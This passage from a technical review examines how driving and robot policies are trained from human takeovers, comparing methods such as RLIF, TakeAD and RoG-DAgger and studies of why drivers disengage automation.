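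The developers can also apply the second rule to the start of the correction, because the person may take over in a situation that is already bad. In that case, braking hard at 15 metres from the van would have a cost above *B* but below that of the alternatives. The policy can learn from this to brake there and to avoid getting there. HG-DAgger trains only on the corrections, so it uses just the ℓ_C term. Spencer and colleagues argue that a policy trained this way learns to recover from bad situations but not to avoid them.

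EIL deliberately treats leaving the robot alone as weak approval. It shows that an action was acceptable, not that the person would have chosen it, so the policy doesn't have to imitate a human where several actions would do. But the supervisor has to intervene consistently and quickly. If a driver regularly tolerates a fault, EIL treats it as acceptable.

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL with a human expert on a simulated and a real driving task, and report that it learned to avoid collisions from scratch with about one minute of human control, or a few hundred samples. EIL did much worse in a later test by Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025). *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* reports that after 10,000 steps on the driving simulator MetaDrive, with a person in control for 69% of them, the resulting policy completed 1% of its test drives. Cai and colleagues were promoting a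 competing method, and EIL compares an action with every alternative, which suits a short list of choices better than MetaDrive's continuous steering and acceleration. Still, the one-minute result probably doesn't carry over to harder driving.

The rule that people intervene the moment an action stops being good enough is a simplification. In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) replace it with a model of how interventions happen, and also train on the moments when the person doesn't intervene. They report that a handful of interventions can be enough to train a policy.

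### The takeover as a penalty

EIL still treats the correction as the best action available. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong et al., 2023) drops that assumption, because noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. The paper's example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that copies the driver learns to slam on the brakes instead of avoiding the situation.

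Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback (RLIF) gives a reward of −1 to the step before each intervention and 0 to all other steps, and needs no other description of the task. The person may control the robot for a few steps before handing it back. Those steps join the training data alongside the policy's own, but RLIF doesn't require the policy to imitate them. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy to cause as few interventions as possible.

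This works only if the timing of the interventions reflects how well the policy is doing. Luo and colleagues model the supervisor with two separate abilities: a policy π_exp, which is how the person would control the robot, and a value function *Q*_ref, which is how the person judges it. The probability of an intervention in situation *s* is

β if *Q*_ref(*s*, π_exp(*s*)) > *Q*_ref(*s*, π(*s*)) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise.

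Here β is a probability close to 1, such as 0.95. The person usually intervenes when they judge their own action better than the policy's by more than a tolerance δ, and occasionally intervenes for no good reason. Someone who is clumsy with a joystick may still be a good judge of when the robot is going wrong.

In simulation, Luo and colleagues used trained policies as supervisors, some of them deliberately poor at the task. The table gives the results with the weakest supervisors, on a scale where a reference expert scores 100. "Judged" interventions follow the formula. HG-DAgger's standard interventions occur when the supervisor's action differs from the policy's by more than a set amount.

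| Task (supervisor's own score) | RLIF, judged | RLIF, random | HG-DAgger, standard | HG-DAgger, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand (about 10) | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 | 9.5 |
| Two-legged walking, Walker2d (about 20) | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 | 19.7 |
| One-legged hopping, Hopper (about 15) | 108.0 | 75.1 | 25.2 | 24.4 |

With judged interventions, RLIF far outperformed the supervisors it learned from. Plain behaviour cloning scored 64.8 on Hopper, well above HG-DAgger, so copying a poor supervisor's corrections may have done more harm than good. However, RLIF had an advantage in this comparison because its interventions came from a value function that could be much better than the supervisor's own control. When both methods received random interventions, RLIF was no better than HG-DAgger on Walker2d but stayed ahead on the other two tasks. RLIF also did worse as Luo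 and colleagues made *Q*_ref less accurate. A person's sense of when a robot is failing would have to be about as informative as a good *Q*_ref to produce gains this large.

Their theory leads to a similar conclusion. Let *V*\* be the value that the best possible policy achieves, and *V*_ref and *V*_exp the values of the policy behind the supervisor's judgement and of the supervisor's own control. If RLIF finds a policy that is optimal for the intervention reward, its shortfall is at most

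min(*V*\* − *V*_ref, *V*\* − *V*_exp) + δε/(1 − γ),

where ε is a rate of disagreement with the supervisor and γ the discount factor. The corresponding bound for DAgger has only *V*\* − *V*_exp in place of the minimum. So the supervisor's skill limits DAgger, while RLIF can benefit from whichever is better, the skill or the judgement. The proof assumes that interventions follow the formula and that the supervisor's own control would not trigger one.

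Luo and colleagues also tested RLIF with a human operator and a real robot arm. The arm learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, succeeding every time after six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes including resets. It learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success in seven rounds. Both tasks are short, and an attentive operator can easily see when they are going wrong. *Q-OIL* (2026), a later study of robot supervision, fits the premise that people judge better than they correct. Its eight participants tended to intervene when the robot's progress had stalled, but their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections.

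Takeovers on the road fit the formula less well. The driver in the first section who took the wheel to park in a side street would give the policy a reward of −1 for driving correctly. RLIF's model allows for some unjustified interventions, but it assumes they are spread evenly over situations. Drivers who turn off at the same side street every evening would teach the policy that the approach to it is dangerous. RLIF also requires the policy to keep practising under supervision while it learns, and Luo and colleagues call the safety of such exploration an open problem.

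### Takeovers as preferences

Preference methods can train on stored takeovers with a loss only slightly more complicated than imitation learning's. These methods differ from one another mainly in who takes over and where the rejected action comes from.

*TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses a program, PDM-Lite, as the expert, partly because companies don't publish their takeover logs. Zhong and colleagues also used PDM-Lite. The program runs alongside the learned policy and takes over for two seconds if it predicts a collision or if its steering differs from the policy's by more than 0.2 on the simulator's steering scale. In the second case, the takeover may only mean that the program would have steered differently.

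Each round begins with DAgger-style imitation. Preference learning follows, using only the latest takeovers. The preferred action is PDM-Lite's, and the rejected action is whatever the policy currently considers most likely in that situation. The loss is the one from the van example with a margin *m* and a constant:

−log σ(β log π(*a*⁺|*s*) − β log π(*a*⁻|*s*) − *m*) + log σ(−*m*).

If the expert's action is already the policy's first choice, *a*⁺ and *a*⁻ are the same and the loss is zero. Training therefore stops pushing once the policy ranks the expert's action first. (The method uses SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model.)

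*CoReVLA* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses a human safety driver in a virtual-reality headset as the expert. The policy, a VLA built on the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, first drives through simulated traffic without the driver. When it collides or gets stuck, the researchers replay the scene with the driver watching, ready to take over. They then use DPO to train the policy to prefer the driver's behaviour to what it did before the takeover. In one scene, the car ahead changes lane and reveals a broken-down vehicle. The original policy kept its speed and braked too late, while the retrained one changed lane in time.

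Cai and colleagues extend the preferences to situations the car hasn't reached yet. Once a second, their method predicts where the car will go if it keeps repeating its current action, and shows the path to the supervisor. If the path leads to a crash, the supervisor takes over early. The method then stores the supervisor's action as preferred and the policy's as rejected, for both the current situation and the first *L* predicted ones. Training adds a preference loss on these pairs to the ordinary imitation loss, −log π(*a*_h|*s*), on the supervisor's actions *a*_h.

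In the van example, the supervisor would see the predicted path at 45 metres and slow down gently. The method would then also record gentle slowing as better than holding speed at 30 and 15 metres, although at 15 metres it is no longer enough. Cai and colleagues express the trade-off as a bound on how far the policy falls short of the human:

*J*(π_h) − *J*(π_n) = *O*(√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist).

*J* is total reward, so higher is better. π_h is the human, π_n is the learned policy, and ε is the training error. δ_pref measures how much the stored human actions differ from what the human would do in the predicted situations, and δ_dist measures how much the situations in the preference data differ from those the policy visits. A larger *L* reduces δ_dist but increases δ_pref. On MetaDrive, the best *L* was four steps, or 0.4 seconds.

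Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, label each action separately rather than in pairs. They label the last ten steps before an intervention undesirable, and the human's corrections and the rest of the robot's actions desirable. Pairs would require a good and a bad action for the same camera image, which a real log rarely contains because a robot that knocks over a cup can't return to the same situation and try a better action.

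For an action *a* and observation *o*, let *r* = log π(*a*|*o*) − log π_ref(*a*|*o*), which measures how much more likely the action has become than under the policy from the start of the round. Training maximises

λ_D σ(*r* − *z*) for desirable actions and λ_U σ(*z* − *r*) for undesirable ones,

where *z* measures how far the whole policy has moved from the earlier one. The weights λ_D and λ_U emphasise desirable actions that the policy still predicts badly and undesirable ones that it still comes close to repeating. Human operators made the corrections with a 3D mouse, in simulation and on a real arm.

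### How much the preferences add

| Method | Who took over | Test | Success rate for comparison | Success rate with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TakeAD, Liu and colleagues | Program with the simulator's true state | Bench2Drive, 220 simulated routes | 25.4% (before takeover training) | 40.8% |
| CoReVLA, Fang and colleagues | Human driver in a headset | Dev10, a subset of Bench2Drive | 20% (before takeover training) | 50% |
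| Predictive Preference Learning, Cai and colleagues | Human with a game controller | MetaDrive, 10,000 training steps | 46% (best competing method) | 76% |
| Action Preference Optimization, Xia and colleagues | Human robot operators | Four simulated tasks | 40.5% (before takeover training) | 48% |
| Same method | Human robot operators | One real insertion task, 20 trials | 65% (before takeover training) | 85% |

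TakeAD's single-round comparison gives the clearest evidence of what preference learning contributes. Imitating the takeovers alone raised the success rate from 25.4% to 29.8%, preference learning alone raised it to 33.2%, and the two together raised it to 34.9%. The preference stage makes ten passes through its data and the imitation stage only one, so longer training may explain part of preference learning's advantage. Four rounds brought further gains, after which the policy stopped improving. It remained far below its teacher, PDM-Lite, which completed 83.5% of the routes. The policy's average error on recorded driving rose slightly, from 0.87 to 0.91 metres, while its closed-loop driving improved, another case where an open-loop score failed to reflect better driving.

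CoReVLA's result is harder to interpret. Fang and colleagues claim an advantage of 15 percentage points over the best earlier method, but most earlier methods were tested on the full benchmark rather than Dev10. Comparing the policy before and after training is fairer, but Dev10 appears to contain only ten routes, in which case the policy completed two before training and five after. The researchers also didn't test a version trained only to imitate the driver's takeovers, so DPO may have contributed little to the improvement.

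Cai and colleagues tested their method with individual parts removed, using a trained policy in place of the human. The complete method succeeded on 81% of test drives. Success fell to 42% without the preference loss and to 4% without the imitation loss, which fits the earlier point that a preference leaves too much unspecified. Replacing the rejected actions with random ones reduced success to 38%, so the policy's actual errors were an important part of the signal. All the tests were in simulation, and Cai and colleagues assume that the supervisor always knows and performs the best action.

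Action Preference Optimization is most usefully compared with imitation on the same interventions. Two imitation methods, DAgger-style training and Sirius, reached 39.0% and 39.5% success on the four simulated tasks, slightly below the policy's original 40.5%. Training on altered versions of three tasks reduced success on the originals from 39.3% to 30.7% with the DAgger-style method, but raised it to 45.3% with Action Preference Optimization. Xia and colleagues credit the reference policy, which discourages large changes. If they are right, much of the benefit may come from preserving the policy's existing skills rather than from the verdicts themselves. The gain on the real robot was four more successes in 20 trials, although success also rose by 20 to 30 percentage points on three altered versions of that task.

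### The plan that nobody carried out

The main objection to building preference pairs from takeovers is that nobody knows whether the plan the driver interrupted would have failed, because the car never carried it out. The driver sees only the beginning of what the car was going to do, whereas a person who compares two answers from a language model can read both. Suppose the policy in the van example had planned to move into an empty lane, and the driver, who couldn't know that, braked. The preference pair would record braking as better than changing lane, although the lane change might have been safe and smoother.

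It applies especially to TakeAD. The method keeps updating the rejected action as the policy changes, so late in training it may reject a manoeuvre that the car wasn't planning when the expert took over. The policy also chooses among 4,096 candidate paths, and the rejected one may be almost identical to the expert's. The preferred action may not be safe either, as Zhong and colleagues found with PDM-Lite. Liu and colleagues discard takeovers in which PDM-Lite crashed, left the route or got stuck, but this checks only the expert's action, not the rejected one.

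A simulator can supply some of the missing evidence. In CoReVLA, a human takes over only in scenes where the policy has already crashed or got stuck, so the researchers have seen it fail there at least once. Cai and colleagues simulate the result of continuing the policy's current action before the supervisor decides whether to intervene. For use outside a simulator, they propose a simple model of the car's motion that treats all other road users as stationary. In their tests, using this model lowered the success rate only slightly, from 81% to 78%. But a prediction that repeats one action for a second can't show whether the policy was about to brake by itself.

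If people often rejected plans that would have worked, the trained policies would probably become needlessly cautious. The driving tests show little sign of this. On Bench2Drive's measure of speed relative to surrounding traffic, TakeAD fell slightly from 194.9 to 193.3, and CoReVLA rose from 91.1 to 145.4. These results don't rule out other kinds of wrongly rejected plan, such as the lane change.

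RLIF and Action Preference Optimization need no pairs and avoid the problem more directly. They mark as bad only actions that the robot carried out soon before the person stopped it. The log records the stop, so neither method has to predict what the next plan would have led to. EIL avoids the problem only in part. Its threshold rules apply to actions that the robot or the person carried out, but its rule for corrections ranks the person's action above every alternative, including a lane change that nobody tried. Xia and colleagues also tested DPO, and it did worse than the original policy, at 37.0%. That is weak evidence against pairs, though, because they created the rejected actions by adding random noise to the policy's predictions instead of using errors the robot had made.

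All three methods still need a rule for which executed actions to treat as bad. RLIF penalises one step and relies on the value function to propagate the penalty to earlier steps. EIL marks a chosen fraction of the run as bad. Xia and colleagues mark ten steps, or half a second at the 20 actions per second of their real-robot demonstrations, even if the robot went wrong several seconds before the intervention.

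## The seconds before a takeover

A car travelling at 15 metres per second and braking at 3.8 m/s² stops in about 30 metres (15² ÷ 7.6). If the braking starts a second and a half later, the car first covers 22.5 metres at its original speed, so it needs about 52 metres in total. If a pedestrian steps into the road 40 metres ahead, a car that brakes at once at 3.8 m/s² stops about ten metres short of the pedestrian. If the policy instead holds its speed and the driver takes over a second and a half later, only 17.5 metres remain, and the driver has to brake at 6.4 m/s² to stop in time.

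The car should have started slowing when the pedestrian stepped out, but the log contains no braking until the takeover. At ten frames a second, that makes fifteen frames with the wrong label, because supervised learning treats whatever the car did as correct. Developers can leave these frames out, as HG-DAgger does, but then the policy gets no example of what to do at 40 metres.

The delay does more damage when a policy outputs paths, because the training target for each frame is the path the car followed over the next six seconds, regardless of who was driving. For the frame where the pedestrian steps out, that path is 22.5 metres at constant speed followed by a hard stop. A policy that copies it learns to plan a late stop from 40 metres away.

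*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives several reasons why people step in late. Supervisors get distracted, and some errors become visible only after they have added up. Supervisors also come to trust a policy as it improves, so they wait to see whether it will recover by itself. The delays of the human experts in the study occurred naturally. Some experts reacted too slowly, some waited, and some took control too late to prevent a crash. In simulation, policies trained on delayed interventions did worse overall than policies trained on prompt ones. If trust does grow in this way, people will tend to correct a good policy later than they corrected its predecessors.

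### Moving the correction earlier

Ren and colleagues try to repair the labels in real fleet logs by moving the human's correction back in time. Their 11,162 takeover segments contain about four million usable frames. For a frame shortly before a takeover, they take the path the car followed from Δ seconds later and slide it back so that it starts at the car's current position. If *p*(*s*) is the car's recorded position *s* seconds after the frame, the points of the new path are

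*p*(0.1*k* + Δ) − *p*(Δ), for *k* = 1 to 60.

They do this for five values of Δ, from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. In the pedestrian example, a shift of 1.5 seconds produces a path in which the car starts braking at the right time, 40 metres from the pedestrian. But the shift keeps the driver's original movements, so the car still brakes at 6.4 m/s². This is harder than necessary, and the car would stop 22.5 metres short.

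Shifted steering can cause worse errors. Drivers steer for a particular point on a bend, and some of the shifted paths on the curved ramp and in a night-time right turn left the drivable area. The researchers drop a shifted path if its initial speed or heading differs from the car's by more than 5 m/s or 30 degrees, but this doesn't remove every unsuitable path. Every shift is also wrong if the driver didn't need to take over.

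They therefore add the deployed policy's own 32 plans as candidates, along with three variants of each, randomly stretched or squeezed lengthwise and sideways. With the recorded path and the five shifted ones, each frame has 134 candidates. A second network, the trajectory scorer, rates every candidate based on the scene around the car.

The scorer learns from two losses. One is an ordinary cross-entropy loss that raises the score of the candidate closest to the path the car actually followed. It has full weight in normal driving and after the takeover, but only a tenth of that weight in the six seconds before the takeover, when the recorded path is suspect. The other loss applies only in those six seconds:

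log(1 + exp(*s*\* − *s̃*)),

where *s*\* is the score of the recorded path and *s̃* is a kind of average over the alternatives (the logarithm of their mean exponentiated score). It pushes the recorded path below the alternatives as a group without naming any one of them as better. This avoids having to judge a plan that nobody carried out. It also means that the scorer must learn what good driving looks like mainly from the other frames.

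The researchers then edit the training targets. Within the six-second window, the highest-scoring candidate replaces the recorded path if it scores more than 0.1 higher. In a sample of training batches, this changed 34% of the targets in the window. All other frames keep their recorded paths. Finally, the researchers retrain the part of the driving policy that plans and selects paths, which doesn't need the scorer when the car is driving.

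### What the edited targets achieved

The test used the reconstructed scenes described in the first section, 587 of which gave valid runs for every method. The paper reports percentages, and the counts below are calculated from them.

| Type of scene | Scenes | Deployed policy | Direct imitation of the logs | Edited targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 213 (86.9%) | 208 (84.9%) | 227 (92.7%) |
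| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 35 (61.4%) | 45 (78.9%) | 47 (82.5%) |
| Passing an obstacle with traffic oncoming | 49 | 20 (40.8%) | 19 (38.8%) | 25 (51.0%) |
| Junction | 189 | 128 (67.7%) | 140 (74.1%) | 146 (77.2%) |
| Unprotected left turn | 47 | 20 (42.6%) | 30 (63.8%) | 34 (72.3%) |
| All | 587 | 416 (70.87%) | 442 (75.30%) | 479 (81.60%) |

Copying the raw logs, including the late responses, improved the policy overall. It made the policy worse at cut-ins and at passing obstacles, but only by five scenes and one scene, respectively. Late labels may not fully explain the drop on cut-ins, because the policy also fell to 84.9% there when the researchers retrained it on the best-scoring of its own 32 plans, without imitating late corrections. The advantage of the edited targets over direct imitation is more convincing, because it amounts to 37 scenes and appears in all five categories.

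Ren and colleagues also varied the maximum shift. With only the half-second shift, the success rate was 75.25%, about the same as with direct imitation. It was 75.93% with shifts of up to 1.5 seconds and 81.48% with shifts of up to 2.5 seconds. Nearly all the benefit came with the two longest shifts, which would make sense if many corrections came about two seconds late. The researchers didn't report results for longer shifts, so the best limit could be above 2.5 seconds.

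The shifted corrections weren't enough on their own, as success was 73.23% without the random variants. With five variants per plan instead of three, it was 78.62%. These small changes affected success enough to suggest that the exact figures depend a good deal on the settings, and perhaps on chance.

Removing the second loss also reduced success from 81.39% to 77.16%. Replacing it with TakeAD-style preference pairs, which treat the recorded takeover path as the better one, reduced success to 76.31%. These pairs reward the late response that the method is meant to remove.

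On ordinary expert driving, the scorer picked the candidate closest to the human's path only 12% of the time. Its choices were on average 1.56 metres from that path, although the best available candidates were within 0.33 metres. This may be why it helps to limit where the scorer can replace targets. When the researchers let it replace any target during automated driving, however small the difference in score, it changed 78% of the targets they sampled from before takeovers, and success fell to 79.36%.

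In one test scene, a pedestrian walks into the car's path. The deployed policy brakes at about 2.5 m/s² and hits the pedestrian, while the retrained policy brakes earlier, reaches 3.8 m/s² and slows almost to a stop. The method was designed to produce this behaviour, but the test has several weaknesses. The replayed traffic is a particular problem because it can't react to earlier braking, as a real following driver or pedestrian would. All the scenes come from takeover logs, so the results don't show whether the retrained policy now brakes needlessly in ordinary traffic. The paper's listed checks cover collisions and invalid outputs but not missed turns, although navigation was the most common problem in the raw logs. The deployed policy passed 71% of these scenes when left alone, so many of the takeovers may not have prevented a collision. The paper reports no road test of the retrained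 policy.

### Filling in the missing labels

In a simulator, developers know where everything was, so they can work out what the car should have done before the takeover. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless starts with written labels. Its method, TakeVLA, retrains SimLingo, a driving model that writes a short sentence about what it intends to do before it outputs a path and speed. The rule-based expert PDM-Lite takes over for 2.5 seconds when, for example, a constant-speed projection shows a collision within a second. The researchers make the labels more urgent, changing "Decelerate to stay behind ..." to "Stop now to avoid a collision ...".

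They also attach these warnings to the last second before the takeover. For those frames, training corrects only the sentence and leaves the path and speed unlabelled. The idea is that writing the warning sooner will also make the policy brake sooner, because its driving depends partly on its own sentence.

The next stage, called Scenario Dreaming, uses reinforcement learning. The researchers rebuild a simplified version of the traffic around a recorded moment, let the policy try eight responses, and simulate each for two seconds. A response loses reward for straying from the expert's path, and 30 points for each step in which the car overlaps another road user. Training makes the policy more likely to produce the responses that score above the average of the eight.

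The table gives the results of the first round on Bench2Drive's 220 routes. Time to collision is averaged over the road users ahead that the car is closing on.

| Training | Routes completed successfully | Average time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| SimLingo before takeover training | 64.84% | 7.23 s |
| With takeover data | 68.52% | 7.56 s |
| With reworded labels | 68.04% | 7.53 s |
| With warnings for the last second | 68.35% | 7.99 s |
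| With reinforcement learning | 68.81% | 8.16 s |

The warnings gave the car more room but hardly changed how many routes it completed. After three rounds, success had reached 73.73%, and the car's speed relative to surrounding traffic was the same as SimLingo's, so the extra room didn't come from driving slowly. When Gao and colleagues took the collision penalty out of the reward and kept only the distance from the expert's path, time to collision fell back to 7.54 seconds. The expert's path during a takeover is a late response, so rewarding closeness to it may have cancelled the effect of the warnings.

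Zhong and colleagues object that one warning covers frames that need very different responses. A car 45 metres from a stopped van should slow gently, while a car 15 metres away may have to swerve. RoG-DAgger therefore gives each frame in the last two seconds its own path and speed. About 30% of PDM-Lite's plans for this period would still have ended in a collision. In the last second alone the figure was 43%, which implies roughly 11% for the second before it, so good labels are much easier to find in that earlier second. When braking can no longer prevent a collision, RoG-DAgger tries paths shifted sideways in steps of 20 centimetres, up to three metres, and keeps the first one it projects to be collision-free.

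These early labels account for much of the method's gain. Training only on what happened after takeovers reduced success on Bench2Drive from 73.51% to 68.04%, a drop of about 12 routes. A conventional DAgger run with PDM-Lite as the expert reached 66.66%, no better than SimLingo before retraining, but that run also lacked RoG-DAgger's takeover timing.

In one of RoG-DAgger's collection runs, the expert takes over only near the estimated point of no return. Taking over sooner would hide the situations the policy gets itself into, and taking over much later would leave the expert no way out. Without this rule, the success rate was 69.86%. The rule depends on having every vehicle's position from a simulator, and Zhong and colleagues stress that their estimated point of no return is not a physical limit, since other drivers might react or a better escape might exist outside the paths they tried.

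There is no such expert in a real workplace, so Li, Della Santina and Kober (2026), in *Old Experience, New Lessons*, relabel the robot's old actions using later versions of the policy. Their method, SeRA, replaces the robot's uncorrected actions throughout the run, whereas Sirius gives a low weight to those before an intervention. After round 20, for example, SeRA runs the fifteen versions trained since round 5 on the camera images from that round. If the actions they predict vary little, the latest version's prediction becomes the new label.

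Fifteen versions of one policy can share the same error, so SeRA doesn't train the robot to copy the label exactly. If *a*_old is the action the robot took and *a*_new the new label, it accepts any action *a* for which

‖*a* − *a*_new‖ ≤ ‖*a*_new − *a*_old‖.

The policy's action only has to be at least as close to the new label as the old action was. Li and colleagues report an 80% success rate at picking tomatoes with a real robot, compared with 40% for a method trained on the same corrections without the relabelled actions.

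### Recognising that a correction is due

Some methods use the seconds before a takeover to learn when help is needed, and leave open what the help should be. Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026), in *When, Where, and What to Correct*, leave the original robot policy unchanged and add a small adjustment to its actions:

*a* = *a*_policy + *g r*,

where *r* is the adjustment and *g*, the gate, is either 0 or 1. They collected 8 to 10 runs per task in which an operator nudged the arm when necessary, then trained a classifier to open the gate.

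When the researchers trained the gate on the states during corrections, it never opened in ten unassisted runs. By the time of those states, the operator had already moved the arm, and a robot working alone doesn't get into quite the same positions. When they trained it on the five states before each correction, it opened in all ten runs. A gate that was always open would also pass this test, but this one was open only 8.5% of the time in one task and 21.3% in another during the robot's later practice. It still missed many corrections. In a task that involved inserting a marker into a groove, it detected only 17 of 36 corrections held out of training.

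The robot then learned the adjustments by reinforcement learning, with task success as the reward. Over three tasks, it succeeded in 27 of 36 attempts, compared with 12 for the original policy. A version that copied the operator's adjustments through the same gate succeeded in only 11. So the operators' timing was useful even though copying their movements was not. The two versions weren't fully comparable, because the copying version could adjust all seven joints freely, while the reinforcement learning version searched only the two or three combinations of joint movements that the operators had mostly used. Singh and colleagues also point out that the gate reflects when a particular operator chose to intervene, so an operator who always waits will train a gate that opens late.

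### Correcting a motion before it happens

Another approach is to collect the data differently so that the correction comes on time. The headset preview in Proactive Human-in-the-Loop (PHIL), the system by Jiang and colleagues described in the second section, is designed for this. While the operator is in control, the policy keeps producing a new plan every half second, which the headset displays. The operator gives back control once the displayed plan looks right. Training then treats each earlier plan as rejected and the motion carried out from the same position as preferred.

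This partly answers the previous section's objection to preference pairs, because the operator has seen the whole rejected plan, though not what it would have led to.

PHIL combines early corrections with preference training, and Jiang and colleagues tested the two separately. The table shows average success rates over four real tasks, with 25 attempts at each.

| Corrections used | Plain imitation (HG-DAgger) | Preference training |
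|---|---|---|
| Five late episodes, no preview | 37% | 31% |
| Five early episodes, with preview | 40% | 54% |
| Two early and three late episodes | 52% | 12% |

On average, plain imitation worked about as well with early corrections as with late ones, though on towel folding it did worse with early ones. The clearest effect of early corrections on imitation was to reduce needless recovery motions, from 214 in 120 successful runs with late corrections to 21 in 120 with early ones. Preference training benefited much more from early corrections, perhaps because they start before anything has gone wrong, so the preferred motion is a better way to do the task rather than an escape from a mistake.

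On the mixed data, plain imitation did nearly as well as PHIL did on early corrections alone, while preference training almost collapsed. The mixed data contains examples of doing the task well and of recovering from mistakes, which would explain the result for imitation. The paper doesn't establish why preference training failed. An unlucky mix could be part of the reason, since each condition had only five episodes, but the failure occurred on all four tasks. Adding previewed corrections to an existing store of ordinary takeovers therefore may not help preference training. A driver at 15 metres per second also has less time to study a preview than an operator beside a robot arm.

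### How far back the blame should reach

Any method that changes or penalises the policy's actions before a takeover needs to decide where the trouble began. The choices vary widely:

| Method | Period before the takeover | What training does with it |
|---|---|---|
| RLIF | One step | Gives a penalty |
| Gate of Singh and colleagues | Five states | Learns to expect a correction |
| Action Preference Optimization | Ten steps (half a second) | Marks the actions undesirable |
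| TakeVLA | One second | Adds a warning in words |
| RoG-DAgger | Two seconds | Supplies a new path and speed |
| Ren and colleagues | Six seconds | Replaces the path if another scores clearly higher |

Suppose the policy should have started braking two seconds before the takeover. If a method marks only the last second as bad, the first ten frames of the error stay in the training data as acceptable driving. Gentle braking would still have worked in those frames, so the policy learns to hold its speed when it should begin to slow. If the method marks the last six seconds as bad, it includes the whole error but also 40 frames of good driving, or 60 metres at 15 metres per second. A policy trained on many such logs may start slowing down on clear roads.

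The fleet-log study keeps about two-thirds of the recorded paths in its six-second window. The scorer decides frame by frame which to keep, and the window only limits where it can remove them. RLIF penalizes a single step, but its value function carries that penalty back to earlier steps. Both methods use a learned estimate instead of a fixed rule about time, and that estimate can also be wrong.

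No single time window is likely to suit every takeover. A driver may respond to a pedestrian within a second, but a car that misses a right turn may have been in the wrong lane for half a minute. Moving the driver's correction 2.5 seconds earlier would not have got the car into the correct lane if the traffic there was dense.

Zhu and colleagues let the window vary by asking supervisors how late they were to intervene. They assume that a person intervenes when the total cost of the policy's recent errors exceeds a tolerance α, which is low for an attentive supervisor and high for a distracted one. Suppose one stretch of driving led to an intervention at α = 5, and another passed without one at α = 3. The first stretch's cost must have been above 5 and the second's no more than 3, so the first was worse. If the tolerances were reversed, either stretch could have the higher cost, so the method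 doesn't compare them.

From many such comparisons, it learns a cost for each action, which should be highest for actions that often precede interventions and are rare elsewhere. Comparisons alone didn't determine the costs precisely enough, so the researchers also add random noise to expert actions and train the cost to match the size of the noise. The policy then learns to imitate the expert's corrections and to choose low-cost actions everywhere else. The researchers report fewer crashes and no loss of performance in simulated driving and with a simulated humanoid. The supervisors can give their estimates after all the data has been collected, and the estimates needn't be exact. Collecting estimates is feasible with a few paid operators, but a carmaker whose customers generate thousands of takeovers would have to infer the delay from the logs.

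## Why people take over

Penalising the seconds before a takeover makes sense only if the driver objected to something that happened in those seconds. For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Level 2 systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, and heard many other reasons. Some drivers took over because they wanted to enjoy driving, and others because a passenger was nervous. Most takeovers involve danger, rule-breaking by the car, discomfort, navigation, personal taste, mistrust or habit. Takeovers with very different reasons can produce nearly identical logs.

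### Different reasons, same log

A driver who switches the system off near a pedestrian may be preventing a collision or just avoiding embarrassment. One of the Tesla users took over as her car neared a corner where a woman was standing with a dog. She didn't expect the car to hit them, but she thought it might turn "really stupidly" and embarrass her. If developers treat her takeover as a response to danger, the policy may learn to drive too cautiously near people standing on corners.

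One user's car followed a vehicle that crossed on a late yellow light. When the light turned red, the car didn't slow down, so the user braked. Another user usually brakes when the traffic ahead slows, because the car stops later than they would, although they are "pretty sure it would stop". Pedal and speed signals would look much the same in both cases, with the driver braking before the policy does, even though the first car was breaking the law and the second driver just didn't trust the car.

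One user switches Autopilot off at a motorway bend where the map is wrong, steers round it and switches the system back on. Another switches it off on winding roads for the pleasure of driving. Neither takeover is very useful for training the policy, because the first problem needs a better map and the second driver wasn't correcting a mistake.

Steering takeovers can be just as ambiguous. *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet*, a Virginia Tech study of 47 vehicles, found that drivers rarely overrode the system by steering. When they did, they were probably changing lanes without signalling out of habit, not correcting the car. But one of the Tesla users had to take over on a straight road because the car had swerved towards a vehicle beside it that a forward-facing camera might not show.

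Some takeovers replace legal driving with illegal driving. After the American road safety regulator objected to FSD Beta rolling through stop signs, several users complained that it came to a full stop. One user takes over at busy junctions because the car hesitates too long, and others switch the system off to exceed the speed limit. A policy that learned from these corrections would drive more like the car's owners, which would mean breaking the law more often.

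### How many takeovers respond to danger

Naturalistic driving studies, which record people's ordinary journeys, suggest that few takeovers are responses to immediate danger. Pnina Gershon and colleagues at MIT studied drivers using Cadillac's hands-free system, Super Cruise. Dalgaard (2021), in *Study Reveals How Drivers Really Use Automation*, reports that they found about ten transfers of control per drive, and that drivers took over because they preferred to drive, not because of danger. The article does not give the percentage of takeovers linked to risk.

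*Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), an earlier MIT study by Lex Fridman and colleagues, examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and found what it called a "tricky situation" in 8,729 of them, or 46%. According to *MIT Study*, a Slashdot summary by Rei, the driver acted early enough to prevent the problem in 90.6% of the tricky situations. Only 4.5% were rapid responses. Rapid responses therefore made up about 2% of all disengagements and early action in tricky situations another 42%, so the share linked to risk is about 2% or about 44%, depending on whether early action counts.

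The drivers were also unusual. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High "Functional Vigilance" Among Autopilot Users* notes that many came from Tesla enthusiast forums, and that those who borrowed MIT's cars had passed a background check and received extra training. It also notes that the study had not been peer reviewed. The article's writer discloses that Fridman had blocked him on Twitter, but his objections are reasonable. Ordinary customers may be less attentive, in which case a larger share of their takeovers would be last-moment responses.

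In *Takeover Context Matters* (2023), Yang, McKerral and colleagues studied what drivers do after taking over by grouping takeovers according to how the car moved in the next ten seconds. The data came from 16 men, eight for each system.

| Movement after the takeover | Super Cruise (214 takeovers) | Autopilot (525 takeovers) |
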